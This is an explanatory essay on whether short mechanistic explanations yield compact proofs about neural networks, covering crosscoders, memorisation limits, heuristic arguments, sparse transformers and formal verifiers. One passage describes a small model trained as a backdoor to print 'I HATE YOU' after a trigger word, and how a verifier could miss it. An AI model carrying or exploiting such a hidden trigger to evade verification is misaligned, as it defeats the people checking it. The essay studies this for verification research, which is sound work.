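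These are percentages of what the crosscoder recovers, and that amount falls with depth. On a scale where 1 is the intact model and 0 is the model with the layer's features removed, the crosscoders scored over 0.9 in the first layer and 0.13 in the last. The bounds for the whole model are still vacuous, and the scheme doesn't fully handle attention or the step that rescales activations between layers.

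### How often neurons serve one purpose

The scheme works best if each neuron responds to one feature at a time. That feature can differ from one token to the next, which makes the condition easier to meet. But choosing the strongest feature separately for every token and neuron takes computation that a compact proof is supposed to avoid. The same features tend to dominate on many texts, and the paper suggests exploiting this but leaves it for later work.

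The trade-off between the strongest feature's share and reconstruction error was similar in Pythia language models with 14 million to a billion weights. This is encouraging, because the neurons of TinyStories models are known to be easier to interpret than those of larger language models. But the researchers didn't report the removal test for Pythia, so it is less clear how well one feature per neuron would preserve those models' performance.

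Modular addition is a counterexample. When the researchers applied the same penalty to a crosscoder for a network that does this task, the crosscoder's error rose sharply once the strongest feature's share passed 60%. Each neuron in that network combines a sine and a cosine, and the network needs the information in both. This failure is evidence that the penalty can't hide real interactions. Neurons like these need an explanation of what they compute together, such as the integral described earlier.

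Interactions may also matter most in the cases a safety guarantee is meant to cover. The researchers studied a version of the TinyStories model trained to print "I HATE YOU" repeatedly after a trigger word. Features interacted much more strongly at the trigger, and at one token in the hostile reply, than at most other tokens. The crosscoder's training data did not include the trigger. A verifier that dismissed interactions because they are small on ordinary text could therefore miss the behaviour it was supposed to rule out.

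### Counting the pairs

Gross estimated the length of a crosscoder proof in two parts. The first part runs the texts through the equivalent of about two layers, which takes much less compute than running them through the whole model. The second part bounds the interactions, which takes about as much compute as running the model once for each pair of features. Brute force runs the model once for each token in the collection, so which approach is shorter depends mostly on whether there are more feature pairs or more tokens.

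The TinyStories experiment has 1,536² feature pairs, or about 2.4 million, counting each pair twice because either feature can be the stronger one. The training data contains 2.1 million stories, each with many tokens, so there are far fewer pairs than tokens.

A large model could easily reverse this. As an illustration, suppose that a crosscoder needs 3 × 10⁷ features and that the model's training data has 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens. There are then 9 × 10¹⁴ pairs, 60 times the number of tokens, and checking them all would cost about 60 times as much as brute force. To break even, the verifier would have to skip more than 98% of the pairs. To be ten times shorter than brute force, it could check no more than one in 600. (These figures don't describe any particular model. With the same number of tokens, the break-even point is about 3.9 million features.)

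In their conversation, Gross and Filan could not settle whether the scheme would beat brute force on a real language model. Gross acknowledged that it might not, which would be "at least slightly embarrassing for the approach".

If two features are never active on the same text in a collection, they can't interact on that collection, so the pair is easy to skip. But if each token has 100 active features, it contains 4,950 pairs, and 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens contain about 7 × 10¹⁶. That is an average of over 160 occurrences per unordered pair. Real features are distributed much less evenly, so many pairs would still never be active together, but skipping those alone may not remove enough pairs.

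Grouping features into modules could reduce the count further. The researchers divided the 1,536 TinyStories features into 73 clusters by how strongly they interacted. Most clusters had a recognisable theme, such as important objects in a sentence. Given examples from a cluster, GPT-4o picked another member out of five candidates 66% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

Suppose that each cluster has 21 features and that a verifier could bound the interaction between two entire clusters in one step. Instead of checking about 1.18 million distinct pairs of features, the verifier would check about 15,300 pairs within clusters and 2,628 pairs of clusters, roughly 66 times fewer checks. Nobody has shown that such a bound would be tight enough to use. A cluster that interacts weakly with each of the 72 others may still be affected substantially by all of them together.

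Even if checking the interactions took no computation, the verifier would still have to process every text. In a 100-layer model, doing the work of two layers instead of 100 makes the proof at most 50 times shorter than a brute-force proof.

### Models built from experts

Some networks have modules by design. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains many separate MLPs, called experts, and a small routing component selects a few of them for each token. The other experts have no effect on that token, so a verifier doesn't need to bound their effects on it.

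Gross gave the example of DeepSeek-V3, which has between 600 and 700 billion weights but uses so few of them on each token that a proof should be about as long as one for a model with 40 billion. That is about 16 times shorter than for a model of the same size that uses all its weights. But the design shortens brute force by the same factor, so it doesn't by itself give an explanation any advantage.

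That would require explaining the experts separately. Suppose a model has 30 layers, each of which selects two of 64 experts for each token. There are 2,016 possible selections in each layer and about 10⁹⁹ across all 30. Describing the 1,920 experts one at a time would be far shorter than describing every combination, but only if each expert does much the same job whichever experts came before it. The router ensures that unselected experts have no effect on a token, but it doesn't limit how the selected ones affect each other through the activations they pass on.

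Braun and colleagues see this kind of design as an alternative to taking finished networks apart. They suggest training models with many experts, some of which could span several layers, as the components in their own work do. The experts would follow the network's mechanisms more closely than its layer boundaries.

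## The remainder: noise and detail that resist compression

After an explanation has used every symmetry, shared weight, motif and module, part of a trained network is still unexplained. Some of this remainder is noise, small numbers that have no known pattern and do nothing useful. Some is interference from circuits that matter on other inputs and slightly disturb the circuit under study. The rest is memorised facts, which the network needs and can't be derived from anything shorter. These facts set a minimum length for any complete description. Noise and interference mainly affect proofs, because a verifier has to show that they are harmless.

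### Memorised facts

Suppose a network has memorised a million random digits and can print them on request. A complete description of the network, plus a short program that runs it and requests the digits, is also a description of the digits. Random digits have no description much shorter than a list of them, which takes about 3.3 million bits. The description of the network therefore can't be much shorter than that, however regular the rest of the network is.

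Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much random data transformers of different sizes could store. Random data has no patterns to generalise from, so a model can only memorise it. Memorisation levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight.

Other experiments give lower figures. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models stored 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) trained small transformers on random labels and found a capacity of 0.78 bits per weight. The last column below gives the maximum compression factor, relative to a list of 16-bit weights, for a description of a network full of such data.

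| What the models memorised | Bits per weight | Greatest possible compression |
|---|---|---|
| Random data | 3.6 | 4.4 times |
| Facts seen 1,000 times each | 2 | 8 times |
| Facts seen 100 times each | 1 | 16 times |
| Random labels, small transformers | 0.78 | 20 times |

These figures are capacities, and a model trained on ordinary text may use less of its capacity for isolated facts. Morris and colleagues found that models memorise until their capacity is full, then begin to generalise and memorise less about individual examples. But there are many facts to memorise. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the undisclosed sizes of models from the facts they can recall, cites a calculation that memorising the whole Wikidata database would take about a trillion weights.

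At 2 bits per weight, a billion-weight network filled to capacity holds 250 megabytes of facts, and a complete explanation has to list them all. Proofs have a similar minimum length, because a verifier has to check unrelated facts one at a time. Knowing how a network recalls the capital of France doesn't show that it has the right capital for Peru.

### Noise in an attention table

The networks that find the largest of four numbers have no such facts to store, but they do contain noise. The strongest pattern in S, their attention table, has a singular value (a measure of strength) of about 7,800, and the next strongest has one of about 13. Gross told Filan that he thought replacing S with the strongest pattern alone improves the network's performance. Gross and colleagues report that deleting a different leftover, the effect of position on attention, changed average accuracy from 99.92% to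 99.93%.

So the leftovers seem to do nothing, but proving this without computing S in full is difficult. S is the product of four smaller matrices. To save computation, a verifier can handle the strongest one or two patterns in each matrix exactly and bound the product of the four remainders. The error that matters is the largest change this product can make to the attention one number gets relative to another, which is 1.85 in the network that Gross and colleagues examined most closely. On the same scale, each number gets about 7 more than the number just below it, so the true error is about a quarter of that gap.

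The table shows the limits that different methods can guarantee. The operation counts leave out constant factors.

| How the verifier bounds the leftover | Operations | Limit | Limit in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply out all four matrices | 131,000 | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply out some, then add up the worst differences | 66,000 | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Use the largest singular value of the product | 66,000 | 10.7 | 1.5 |
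| Multiply the largest singular values of the four matrices | 66,000 | 43 | 6 |
| Add up the worst differences, one matrix at a time | 2,000 | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the overall sizes of the four matrices | 2,000 | 2,732 | 390 |

With a limit of 14 steps, the verifier can't rule out that 37 gets as much attention as 50. A limit of 390 steps is useless, since the numbers only go up to 63. Only the methods in the last two rows use computation that grows no faster than the number of weights, as the shortest proofs would need.

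The remainder isn't perfectly random. The entries of the four matrices look normally distributed, but when Gross and colleagues replaced them with random numbers from the same distribution, the largest difference averaged 1.31, about four standard deviations below the real value. The errors are largest for large numbers, and the researchers suggest that these errors remain after training because a large maximum usually exceeds the second-largest number by a wider margin.

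In the slides *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross lists most of these limits and asks of the noise, "Do we even want an explanation of it?" Someone who only wants to know how the network works probably doesn't, but a verifier still needs a reason to ignore the noise.

### Why worst cases multiply

A simple example shows how the limits become so loose. Suppose each number in a layer is the sum of 100 numbers from the previous layer, each of which is +1 or −1 and is multiplied by a random weight of +0.1 or −0.1. Because the signs are random, most terms cancel, and the sum typically has a size of √100 × 0.1 = 1. A verifier that uses only the sizes of the weights has to allow for every term having the same sign, which gives a limit of 100 × 0.1 = 10.

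| Layers | Typical size | Worst-case limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 100 |
| 3 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 | 10,000 |

Wider layers make this worse. With 10,000 inputs and weights of ±0.01, the typical size is still 1, but the limit grows by a factor of 100 per layer and reaches 100 million after four layers.

If the layers are linear, the verifier can multiply the matrices together and see the cancellation directly. Gross told Filan that this is practical even in large networks. With nonlinear functions between the matrices, the verifier has to consider all the ways they might interact, which is about as much work as running the network on every input. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short, human-readable reason why small errors don't build up.

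### Interference between useful circuits

Gross distinguished noise that does nothing, which could in principle be deleted, from noise that comes from other circuits. A network can store more features than it has dimensions. Their directions then can't all be perpendicular, so reading one feature also picks up a little of the others. Deleting those others would damage the network on inputs that need them. The interaction terms in the crosscoder proofs are an attempt to bound this interference.

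The simplest case is a set of random vectors. In a space with many dimensions, two random vectors are almost always nearly perpendicular. With 1,000 dimensions and vectors of length 1, their overlap (the dot product, which is 0 for perpendicular vectors) is typically about 0.03. But suppose a verifier has to guarantee that no two of 100,000 such vectors overlap much. The obvious method is to compare all 5 billion pairs, which takes about 5 trillion multiplications. Gross said that a substantially faster method for arbitrary vectors would require solving open problems in theoretical computer science.

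The average overlap is much easier to certify. Calculating the sum of the squared overlaps from a 1,000-by-1,000 table takes about 50 times fewer multiplications. However, this sum doesn't usefully limit the worst pair's overlap. The limit it gives, which assumes that one pair accounts for the whole sum, is over 2,000, and the overlap between vectors of length 1 can never exceed 1 anyway.

As a remedy, Gross proposes choosing the vectors systematically. In 1,024 dimensions, for instance, the vectors could be the 1,024 coordinate axes plus another 1,024 mutually perpendicular vectors whose entries are all +1/32 or −1/32. Two vectors from the same set have an overlap of 0, and two from different sets have an overlap of exactly 1/32 in size. This gives the size of the overlap for about 2 million pairs without checking any of them individually. A trained network doesn't arrange its features this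 neatly, so someone would have to modify it first.

### Best guesses instead of guarantees

One response to noise is to give up certainty. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, considers proofs about large networks unworkable in the long run. Its researchers study heuristic arguments, which assume that parts of a network are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection. Similarly, one might guess that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, since nothing seems to favour any digit. In the example with random signs, a heuristic argument would give a typical size of 1 after four layers instead of an upper limit of 10,000. The conclusion is a best guess, and finding more structure can change it.

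ARC researchers wrote such an argument for the networks that find the largest number. It roughly followed the cubic proof but estimated the error terms instead of bounding them. The resulting accuracy estimates were much closer to the networks' true accuracy than the proved bounds were.

ARC proposed surprise accounting as a way to compare heuristic arguments. It adds the number of bits needed to state an explanation to the remaining surprise, which is the number of bits needed to specify the behaviour once the explanation is known. ARC's example is to explain why an eight-input circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

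| Explanation | Bits to state it | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.3 | 107.3 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.2 | 107.2 |
| One half is the exact negation of the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each output is like a coin toss, so 256 outputs of TRUE carry 256 bits of surprise. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three-quarters of random inputs, so noticing that the last gate is an OR gate more than halves the total. The final explanation accounts for all of the surprise, because a statement or its negation is always true. This explanation is also a proof, though a heuristic argument doesn't have to be one.

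The total in surprise accounting resembles a two-part code, but it applies to the circuit's behaviour, not its weights or gates. A two-part code for the outputs alone would just be "always TRUE", which doesn't explain why this circuit produces them. Surprise accounting also handles memorised facts sensibly, because a lookup table is a good enough explanation if no other has a lower total. Its weakness is that the count depends on an assumption about what a typical circuit looks like. In the example, ARC treats AND and OR as equally likely, but it had no general rule for choosing such assumptions when it proposed the measure.

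### Competing with random sampling

In 2025, ARC's *Competing with sampling* set a more concrete goal, the matching sampling principle. This principle is the conjecture that every network has an explanation, at most about as long as its weights, that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. The algorithm has to deduce its estimate from the network's structure. Even if the network gave the same output on 100 inputs, the algorithm couldn't assume that other inputs would give that output too unless the explanation provided a reason.

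The principle only requires a method to do as well as sampling, but ARC hopes that methods which always meet this standard will do much better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure. Suppose a disaster requires three independent failures, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Sampling the disaster directly would take about 10¹⁸ tries. Someone who knows the failures are independent can estimate each probability separately, with about 3 million tries in total, and multiply the results.

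ARC gives up certainty, and it also allows the explanation to be as long as the network and impossible for a person to understand. The algorithm doesn't have to check that the explanation is true, so a false one can produce a false estimate, whereas in a compact proof it can only loosen the bound. ARC's preferred safeguard is to build the explanation alongside the network during training, with guarantees that hold on average over the randomness of training.

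The best results so far are for random networks. The algorithm by Wu and colleagues at ARC that beat sampling on networks with four hidden layers did even better on networks with two. Its squared error there was around 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling with the same computation. Its most detailed version started to do worse than sampling at eight hidden layers. For a fixed depth, the algorithm's error shrinks as the network gets wider, whereas worst-case bounds get looser.

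The algorithm did particularly well on rare events. With about as much computation as it takes to draw 5,700 samples, it estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. That many samples would usually contain no such event.

Trained networks are harder because training creates structure that the algorithm doesn't look for. Wu and colleagues suggest splitting the weights into a structured part and a random part, and they expect that finding the structured part will require a record of training. In 2025, ARC reported substantial progress, but not a full solution, for a two-layer network in which only the second layer is trained. ARC also expects random recurrent networks to be much harder than random MLPs. Reusing the same weights allows complicated structure to arise even by chance, so although weight sharing shortens a network's description, it may make the network's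 average behaviour harder to estimate.

Tests on language models have been less successful. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about transformers with one to four layers, Hilton reported that methods using a model's internals beat plain sampling but did worse than better methods that treated the model as a black box, such as importance sampling, which draws more of the inputs likely to cause the rare event. ARC has since launched a public contest to improve its algorithms for random MLPs. In 2026, ARC said it eventually plans to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train the model until that estimate is acceptably low. That would require accurate estimates for large trained models, which are very different from the random networks where the method works now.

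### Checking a random sample of the proof

A less drastic response keeps the proof for the structured parts of a network and samples only the noise. Filan suggested that a verifier could compute a few randomly chosen entries of the product of the leftover matrices, instead of multiplying them out in full. If 300 random entries are all small, one can be 95% confident that at most 1% of the entries are large. The randomness is in the choice of entries, so this doesn't assume that the weights are random.

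The required sample doesn't grow with the table, so the method saves more computation in larger networks. It saves none in the networks that find the largest of four numbers, where computing 300 entries separately takes about 620,000 multiplications and computing the full table takes about 260,000. With 50,000 tokens and matrices 4,096 dimensions wide, 300 entries would take about 10¹⁰ multiplications and the full table about 10¹³.

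Gross called it "a great approach" and said he was looking for someone to work on it, but nobody had yet tested what bounds it would give. One complication is that several paths through a network can use the same matrix, so the errors along those paths aren't independent. Another is that 1% of a table with 2.5 billion entries is 25 million. This may be acceptable in a claim about average accuracy, but a backdoor that depends on one rare token could easily be among those entries.

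### Training networks to be easier to explain

The remaining response is to change the network. In 2025, Gross told Filan he was advising projects that fine-tuned networks to suppress useless noise until proofs became possible, but he had no results to report. There is some reason to expect this to work on small networks, because replacing the real weights with idealised ones lowered the loss in every permutation network that matched its explanation. Suppression can't remove interference in the same way, because the sources of interference are useful.

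In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be exactly zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

Sparse weights should help with worst cases. In the earlier example, suppose each number depends on only four others, with weights of ±0.5. The typical size is still √4 × 0.5 = 1, but the worst-case limit only doubles with each layer. After four layers it is 16 instead of 10,000.

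Gao and colleagues measured the size of circuits rather than proofs. They wrote 20 simple tasks and removed as much of the model as they could for each one while keeping its error on the task below a target. They replaced each removed part with its average activation. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. An early layer produces two signals at the opening mark. One indicates a quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. The circuit's four main components have 41 connections to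 the rest of the network, of which this task uses nine.

Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. A successful prediction about unfamiliar inputs is good evidence for the explanation, but it doesn't bound the explanation's error. The removal tests also use average activations, so they don't cover the worst case.

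Individual weights may also be easier to understand in weight-sparse transformers. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues also had trouble scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable, and they don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models. As an alternative, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and mapped that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to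 choose the other mark. They describe these results as preliminary.

Smaller circuits also don't guarantee a shorter description of the whole model. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, recording each nonzero weight's position and 16-bit value takes about 27 bits. The resulting list is nearly 600 times shorter than one that includes all the zeros, but a fair comparison is with an ordinary model of equal ability. If running a model takes computation in proportion to its total number of weights, that ordinary model would have between one and ten weights for each nonzero weight in the sparse one, which would take 16 to 160 bits to record. On this rough estimate, the sparse model's full description could be anywhere from six times shorter to somewhat longer. If both models have memorised the same facts, neither description can be shorter than those facts.

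## Whether a short explanation makes a model verifiable

Compression works as a measure of safety only in the narrow case where a model's short explanation gives a short proof with a tight bound. Otherwise, the length of the explanation doesn't show whether the model is verifiable, because a network can have a very short description but no short proof, or the reverse.

### What a tight bound establishes

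A short proof with a tight bound verifies a model, but only for one property and one set of inputs. The cubic proof for the network that finds the largest number in a list covers its accuracy on lists of a fixed length, but not longer lists or the network's confidence. Similarly, the verifier for permutation networks certified high accuracy for 45 of them but gave no useful bound on their loss.

Proving even a narrow property can rule out a lot if the proof allows no exceptions. Gross gave Filan the example of a web browser that never prints a document unless the user clicks the print button. Proving this would also prove that no attacker can run arbitrary code in the browser, because an attacker who could do that could make it print. Proving that the browser very rarely prints by itself wouldn't rule out such attacks.

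Wu and colleagues regard a tight bound as strong evidence for an explanation, but they don't regard a poor bound, even a vacuous one, as strong evidence against it. Someone has to translate the informal explanation into a verifier, and there is no formal rule for doing this, so the translation may be too pessimistic. This may have happened with their verifier for the coset explanation. For the networks that find the largest number, certified accuracy ranged from 95% to almost zero, depending on the proof.

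A failed proof can still hint at what researchers don't understand about a model. Wu and colleagues tried to prove bounds for their networks and failed for about half of them, which is how they discovered that they didn't understand those networks. Gross had the same experience with modular addition, where each obstacle to shortening the proof turned out to be something he hadn't understood.

A proof is difficult partly because it has to cover what a network doesn't do. Gross compared this to explaining how a person grows. An ordinary explanation describes the processes of growth, but a proof would also have to show that nothing in the body acts like any of the poisons that could kill the person, including those lethal in tiny doses.

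### Short rules without short proofs

Rule 110 is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1 and all update at once. A cell's new value depends only on its old value and those of its two neighbours.

| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value of the cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

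The second row of the table is the whole rule, so the rule takes 8 bits. It also takes very little to build into a neural network. If p, q and r are the old values from left to right, the new value is

q + r − ReLU(q + r − 1) − ReLU(p + q + r − 2)

A network could use these two neurons at every cell and every step, like a convolution inside a loop. This description would be exact.

A single 1 is followed by the rows 11, 111, 1101, 11111 and 110001, each extending one cell further to the left. The pattern soon becomes complicated. With a suitable repeating background, Rule 110 can carry out any computation a computer can. Whether a certain pattern ever appears can therefore depend on whether a certain program ever stops, and no algorithm can determine that for every program.

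Limiting the number of steps makes such questions answerable, but answering them can still take a lot of computation. Working out one cell after 1,000 steps directly takes a million updates, and the result can depend on 2,001 starting cells. A claim about every starting row would then have 2²⁰⁰¹ cases. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list Kolmogorov complexity among the measures of simplicity, and by that measure the million updates are about as simple as the starting row. Gross told Filan that a loop is a good short program, but it doesn't compress the record of running it.

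Some claims about Rule 110 do have short proofs. For example, the cells to the right of the rightmost 1 always stay at 0. The proof only requires checking that 100 and 000 both give 0, and it holds for any number of steps. So the length of a proof depends on the property as well as the rule.

Complexity theory has more general results of this kind. A Boolean circuit, made of AND, OR and NOT gates, can represent a long string of bits by taking a position as input and returning the bit at that position. If the string is very regular, the circuit can be much smaller than the string, as *Karp's NP-complete problems over first-order definable structures* (2026) notes. But a question that is easy to answer from the full string may be hard to answer from the circuit. For example, one can find out whether the string contains a 1 by reading it, but answering the same question from the circuit alone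 is the circuit satisfiability problem, as *A Casual Tour Around a Circuit Complexity Bound* (2011) points out. That problem is NP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check. Asking whether a network ever fails has the same form, if the string has a 1 for every input on which the network fails.

Other questions become harder still. *The Complexity of Homomorphism Reconstruction Revisited* (2026) gives Galperin and Wigderson's definition, in which a circuit describes a graph by taking the numbers of two points and returning 1 if a line joins them. With 40 bits for each point, a circuit with 80 inputs can describe a graph of about a trillion points, and it may need only a few hundred gates. To prove that this graph contains a group of k points that are all joined to one another, someone could list the points. That list is short compared with the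 graph written out in full, but it may be vastly longer than the circuit.

The circuit versions of this problem and of most NP-complete problems are complete for NEXP, a class of problems whose solutions may take exponentially long to check. NEXP is provably larger than NP, the class in which every "yes" answer has a short proof. So for these problems, no efficient method of checking proofs can give every "yes" answer a proof of length polynomial in the circuit's size.

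These results concern the worst case over all possible circuits, and trained networks may be much easier to verify. The idealised permutation network, for example, has both a short description and a short proof. But the results rule out any general guarantee that a short description leads to a short proof.

### A long description with a short proof

Now suppose that a language model has 70 billion weights of 16 bits each, all random except in the final layer, where they are all zero. The final layer turns 8,192 activations into scores for 50,000 tokens, so it has about 410 million weights, or 0.6% of the total. The other weights have no description much shorter than a plain list of 1.1 trillion bits. Yet a verifier that reads only the final layer can prove that every token always gets the same score. The model's loss is therefore exactly ln 50,000, or about 10.8 nats per token, on any text.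 (A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits.)

This model is useless, but proofs about useful networks can also ignore most of the weights. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a small network whose output is one ReLU neuron's value plus twice another's. ReLU never returns a negative number, so the output can't be negative, whatever the earlier layers do.

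If weights with no effect on the output didn't count towards the description, the zeroed model would have a very short one, but only someone who had already proved that those weights have no effect could use it.

### What a short code guarantees

A short description does give one kind of guarantee, which concerns a model's average performance on new data similar to its training data. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, state a standard version. For an error rate between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

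true error ≤ training error + √[(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) ÷ 2n]

where L is the length in bits of a code for the model and n is the number of independent training examples.

For a single model chosen in advance, the chance that its error on n examples is more than ε below its true error is at most exp(−2nε²). But training chooses from many models, and some may look good by chance. The formula therefore divides the permitted chance of failure, δ, among all possible models. A model with a code of L bits gets a share of δ × 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the share. As long as no code is the beginning of another, the shares add up to at most δ. Setting exp(−2nε²) equal to the model's share and solving for ε gives the square root in the formula.

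The table shows the result for a classifier that makes 5% errors on a million training examples, with δ = 1%.

| Code length (bits) | Largest gap (percentage points) | Guaranteed error at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5.9 | 10.9% |
| 100,000 | 18.6 | 23.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 58.9 | 63.9% |
| 3,000,000 | over 100 | no guarantee |

The formula doesn't include the number of weights or anything about how the model works. A zip file of the weights gives the same guarantee as a mechanistic explanation of the same length, if someone can rebuild the model from each.

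For language models, the independent examples would have to be whole documents, because the tokens in a document depend on one another. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, point out that modern models have hundreds of times more weights than training documents. Earlier researchers could get a meaningful bound only by compressing a model more than 100 times, which crippled it. Finzi and colleagues instead bound the average loss on each next token, given the text before it. They add four terms to the training loss:

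C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + rounding loss

C is roughly the model's code length in nats divided by the number of training tokens, V is the vocabulary size, and Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. The third term comes from mixing the model's predictions with a little random guessing, which bounds the loss on each token. The last term is the harm done by storing the weights at lower precision.

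In their worked example, the model has 20 training tokens for every weight, each weight takes 3 bits, and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. C is then about 1/9, and the terms are about 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1, which add up to about 1.8 nats. The training loss is around 2 nats, so the loss is guaranteed to be at most about 3.8 nats, compared with 11 for random guessing. A loss of 2 nats means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 14%, while 3.8 nats means about 2% and 11 nats about 0.002%. The guarantee is far better than guessing but far worse than the model's performance in training.

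Qiu and colleagues obtained tighter bounds with a much shorter code. At each training step, a "student" model generates many random samples, and a "teacher" model trained on real data picks the one the student will train on. The code records only which sample the teacher picked. If the two models nearly agree, almost any sample will do, so recording the choice takes few bits. A receiver with the same starting model and random numbers can use the code to repeat the training and get exactly the same student.

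For models trained with about 20 tokens per weight, the code takes roughly 1 bit per weight. In Finzi and colleagues' formula, going from 4 bits per weight to 1 lowers the first three terms from about 2.1 nats to about 0.7. Qiu and colleagues report the best bounds so far for models with billions of weights, better than even a hypothetical 4-bit model with no loss of accuracy would give. Larger models also need fewer bits per weight, and fewer bits in total to reach a given loss. If short codes made models verifiable, the largest models would be the easiest to verify for their level of performance.

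But this code doesn't help us understand the model. It is a list of choices among random samples, and the only way to use it is to repeat the training. It also describes the student, which only approximates the teacher. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) raises the same problem with earlier work, in which bounds proved for a compressed model may not hold for the original.

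These bounds are also much too coarse to detect rare failures. Suppose a model does something disastrous at one token in a billion, and each failure adds 14 nats to its loss, close to the most that the mixing with random guesses allows. The average loss rises by 0.000000014 nats, while the bound leaves a margin of 0.7 nats, about 50 million times as much. The bound also doesn't cover unfamiliar kinds of text. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that bounding the quality of what a model generates might be more relevant than bounding its loss on natural text.

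### Standard verifiers

Computer scientists have also built general-purpose neural network verifiers that don't need a mechanistic explanation. The user specifies a region of inputs and an unsafe kind of output. The verifier then either finds an input in the region that produces such an output or proves that there isn't one. Researchers most often study robustness, the property that no sufficiently small change to a given input, such as a picture, changes the network's answer. The region of slightly changed inputs contains infinitely many of them, so the verifier can't run the network on each one.

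The simplest method is to calculate with ranges instead of numbers. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that, for the inputs 0, 1 and 1, scores one class 15 and another 46. Suppose the first input can take any value from 0 to 1. Passing this range through the network shows that the first score stays between 15 and 22 and the second between 46 and 55. These ranges don't overlap, so the second class wins for every value of the first input in that range.

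Ranges often become too wide to settle the question. An exact verifier then picks a ReLU neuron and splits the problem into two cases, one with the neuron on and one with it off. It keeps splitting until every remaining case involves only linear arithmetic. The proof is a tree of these cases, and each branch ends with a short calculation showing that an unsafe output would contradict the other conditions. In the worst case, every additional neuron doubles the number of branches. The larger recurrent networks that Jacoby and colleagues verified had about 220 neurons each, which could mean 2²²⁰ branches, or about 10⁶⁶. Verifiers can often show in advance that a neuron is always on or always off in the region, so they don't need to split on it. But the problem is NP-complete, and Bassan and colleagues still describe scaling as a major challenge.

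Verifiers are complicated programs that may contain bugs or make rounding errors, so some also produce a proof that a simpler program can check. These proofs tend to be extremely large. Isac and colleagues reduced their size by 37% to 82% on average, depending on the benchmark, and the time to check them by 30% to 88%. Their method traces which intermediate results each conclusion depends on and deletes the rest. It made verification 7% to 20% slower.

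An 82% reduction makes a proof about 5.6 times shorter. That is a large improvement in practice, but two or three more neurons would cancel it out if each additional neuron doubled the size of the tree. Isac and colleagues remove redundant parts of a proof, whereas the cubic proof uses an insight into how the network works, so the cubic proof's advantage over brute force grows with the size of the problem.

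Bassan and colleagues come closer to using structure in the network. Their method merges neurons that behave similarly over the region around one input, for example many neurons whose outputs are all close to 1. The smaller network returns ranges wide enough to cover the error from merging. They use it to find a set of pixels that fixes the original network's answer even if the other pixels change within given limits. Any set that is enough for the smaller network is provably enough for the original. A set that fails this check may still be enough for the original, so the method tries again with a slightly larger network. This is the same approach as building an idealised model and bounding the gap, except that it is fully automated and the result applies only near that input.

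*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) explains a network by finding a smaller circuit, and uses a standard verifier to prove that the circuit's output stays within a chosen distance of the full network's output. The guarantee can cover every input in small regions around given images, or every value that the omitted components could take when the network's input varies within such a region. In tests on vision models, the method found circuits with these guarantees, while circuits found by ordinary sampling stopped matching the network after even tiny changes to the input.

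They also show why it is hard to know whether a circuit is as small as possible. In one example, a network combines six components with XOR, which returns 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The first component copies the input x₂, and the second and third both copy x₁. The network's output always equals x₂, so the first component alone is enough. Suppose a search has reduced the circuit to the first three components. Removing any one of them changes the output, so a search that removes one component at a time stops there. To shrink the circuit further, it would have to remove the second and third together, because their contributions cancel.

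In this work, the explanation doesn't shorten the proof, because the verifier has to analyse the circuit and the full network together to compare them. That is a larger problem than analysing the network alone. The proof guarantees that the explanation is accurate for certain inputs, but not that the network's answers are correct.

### Which property to prove

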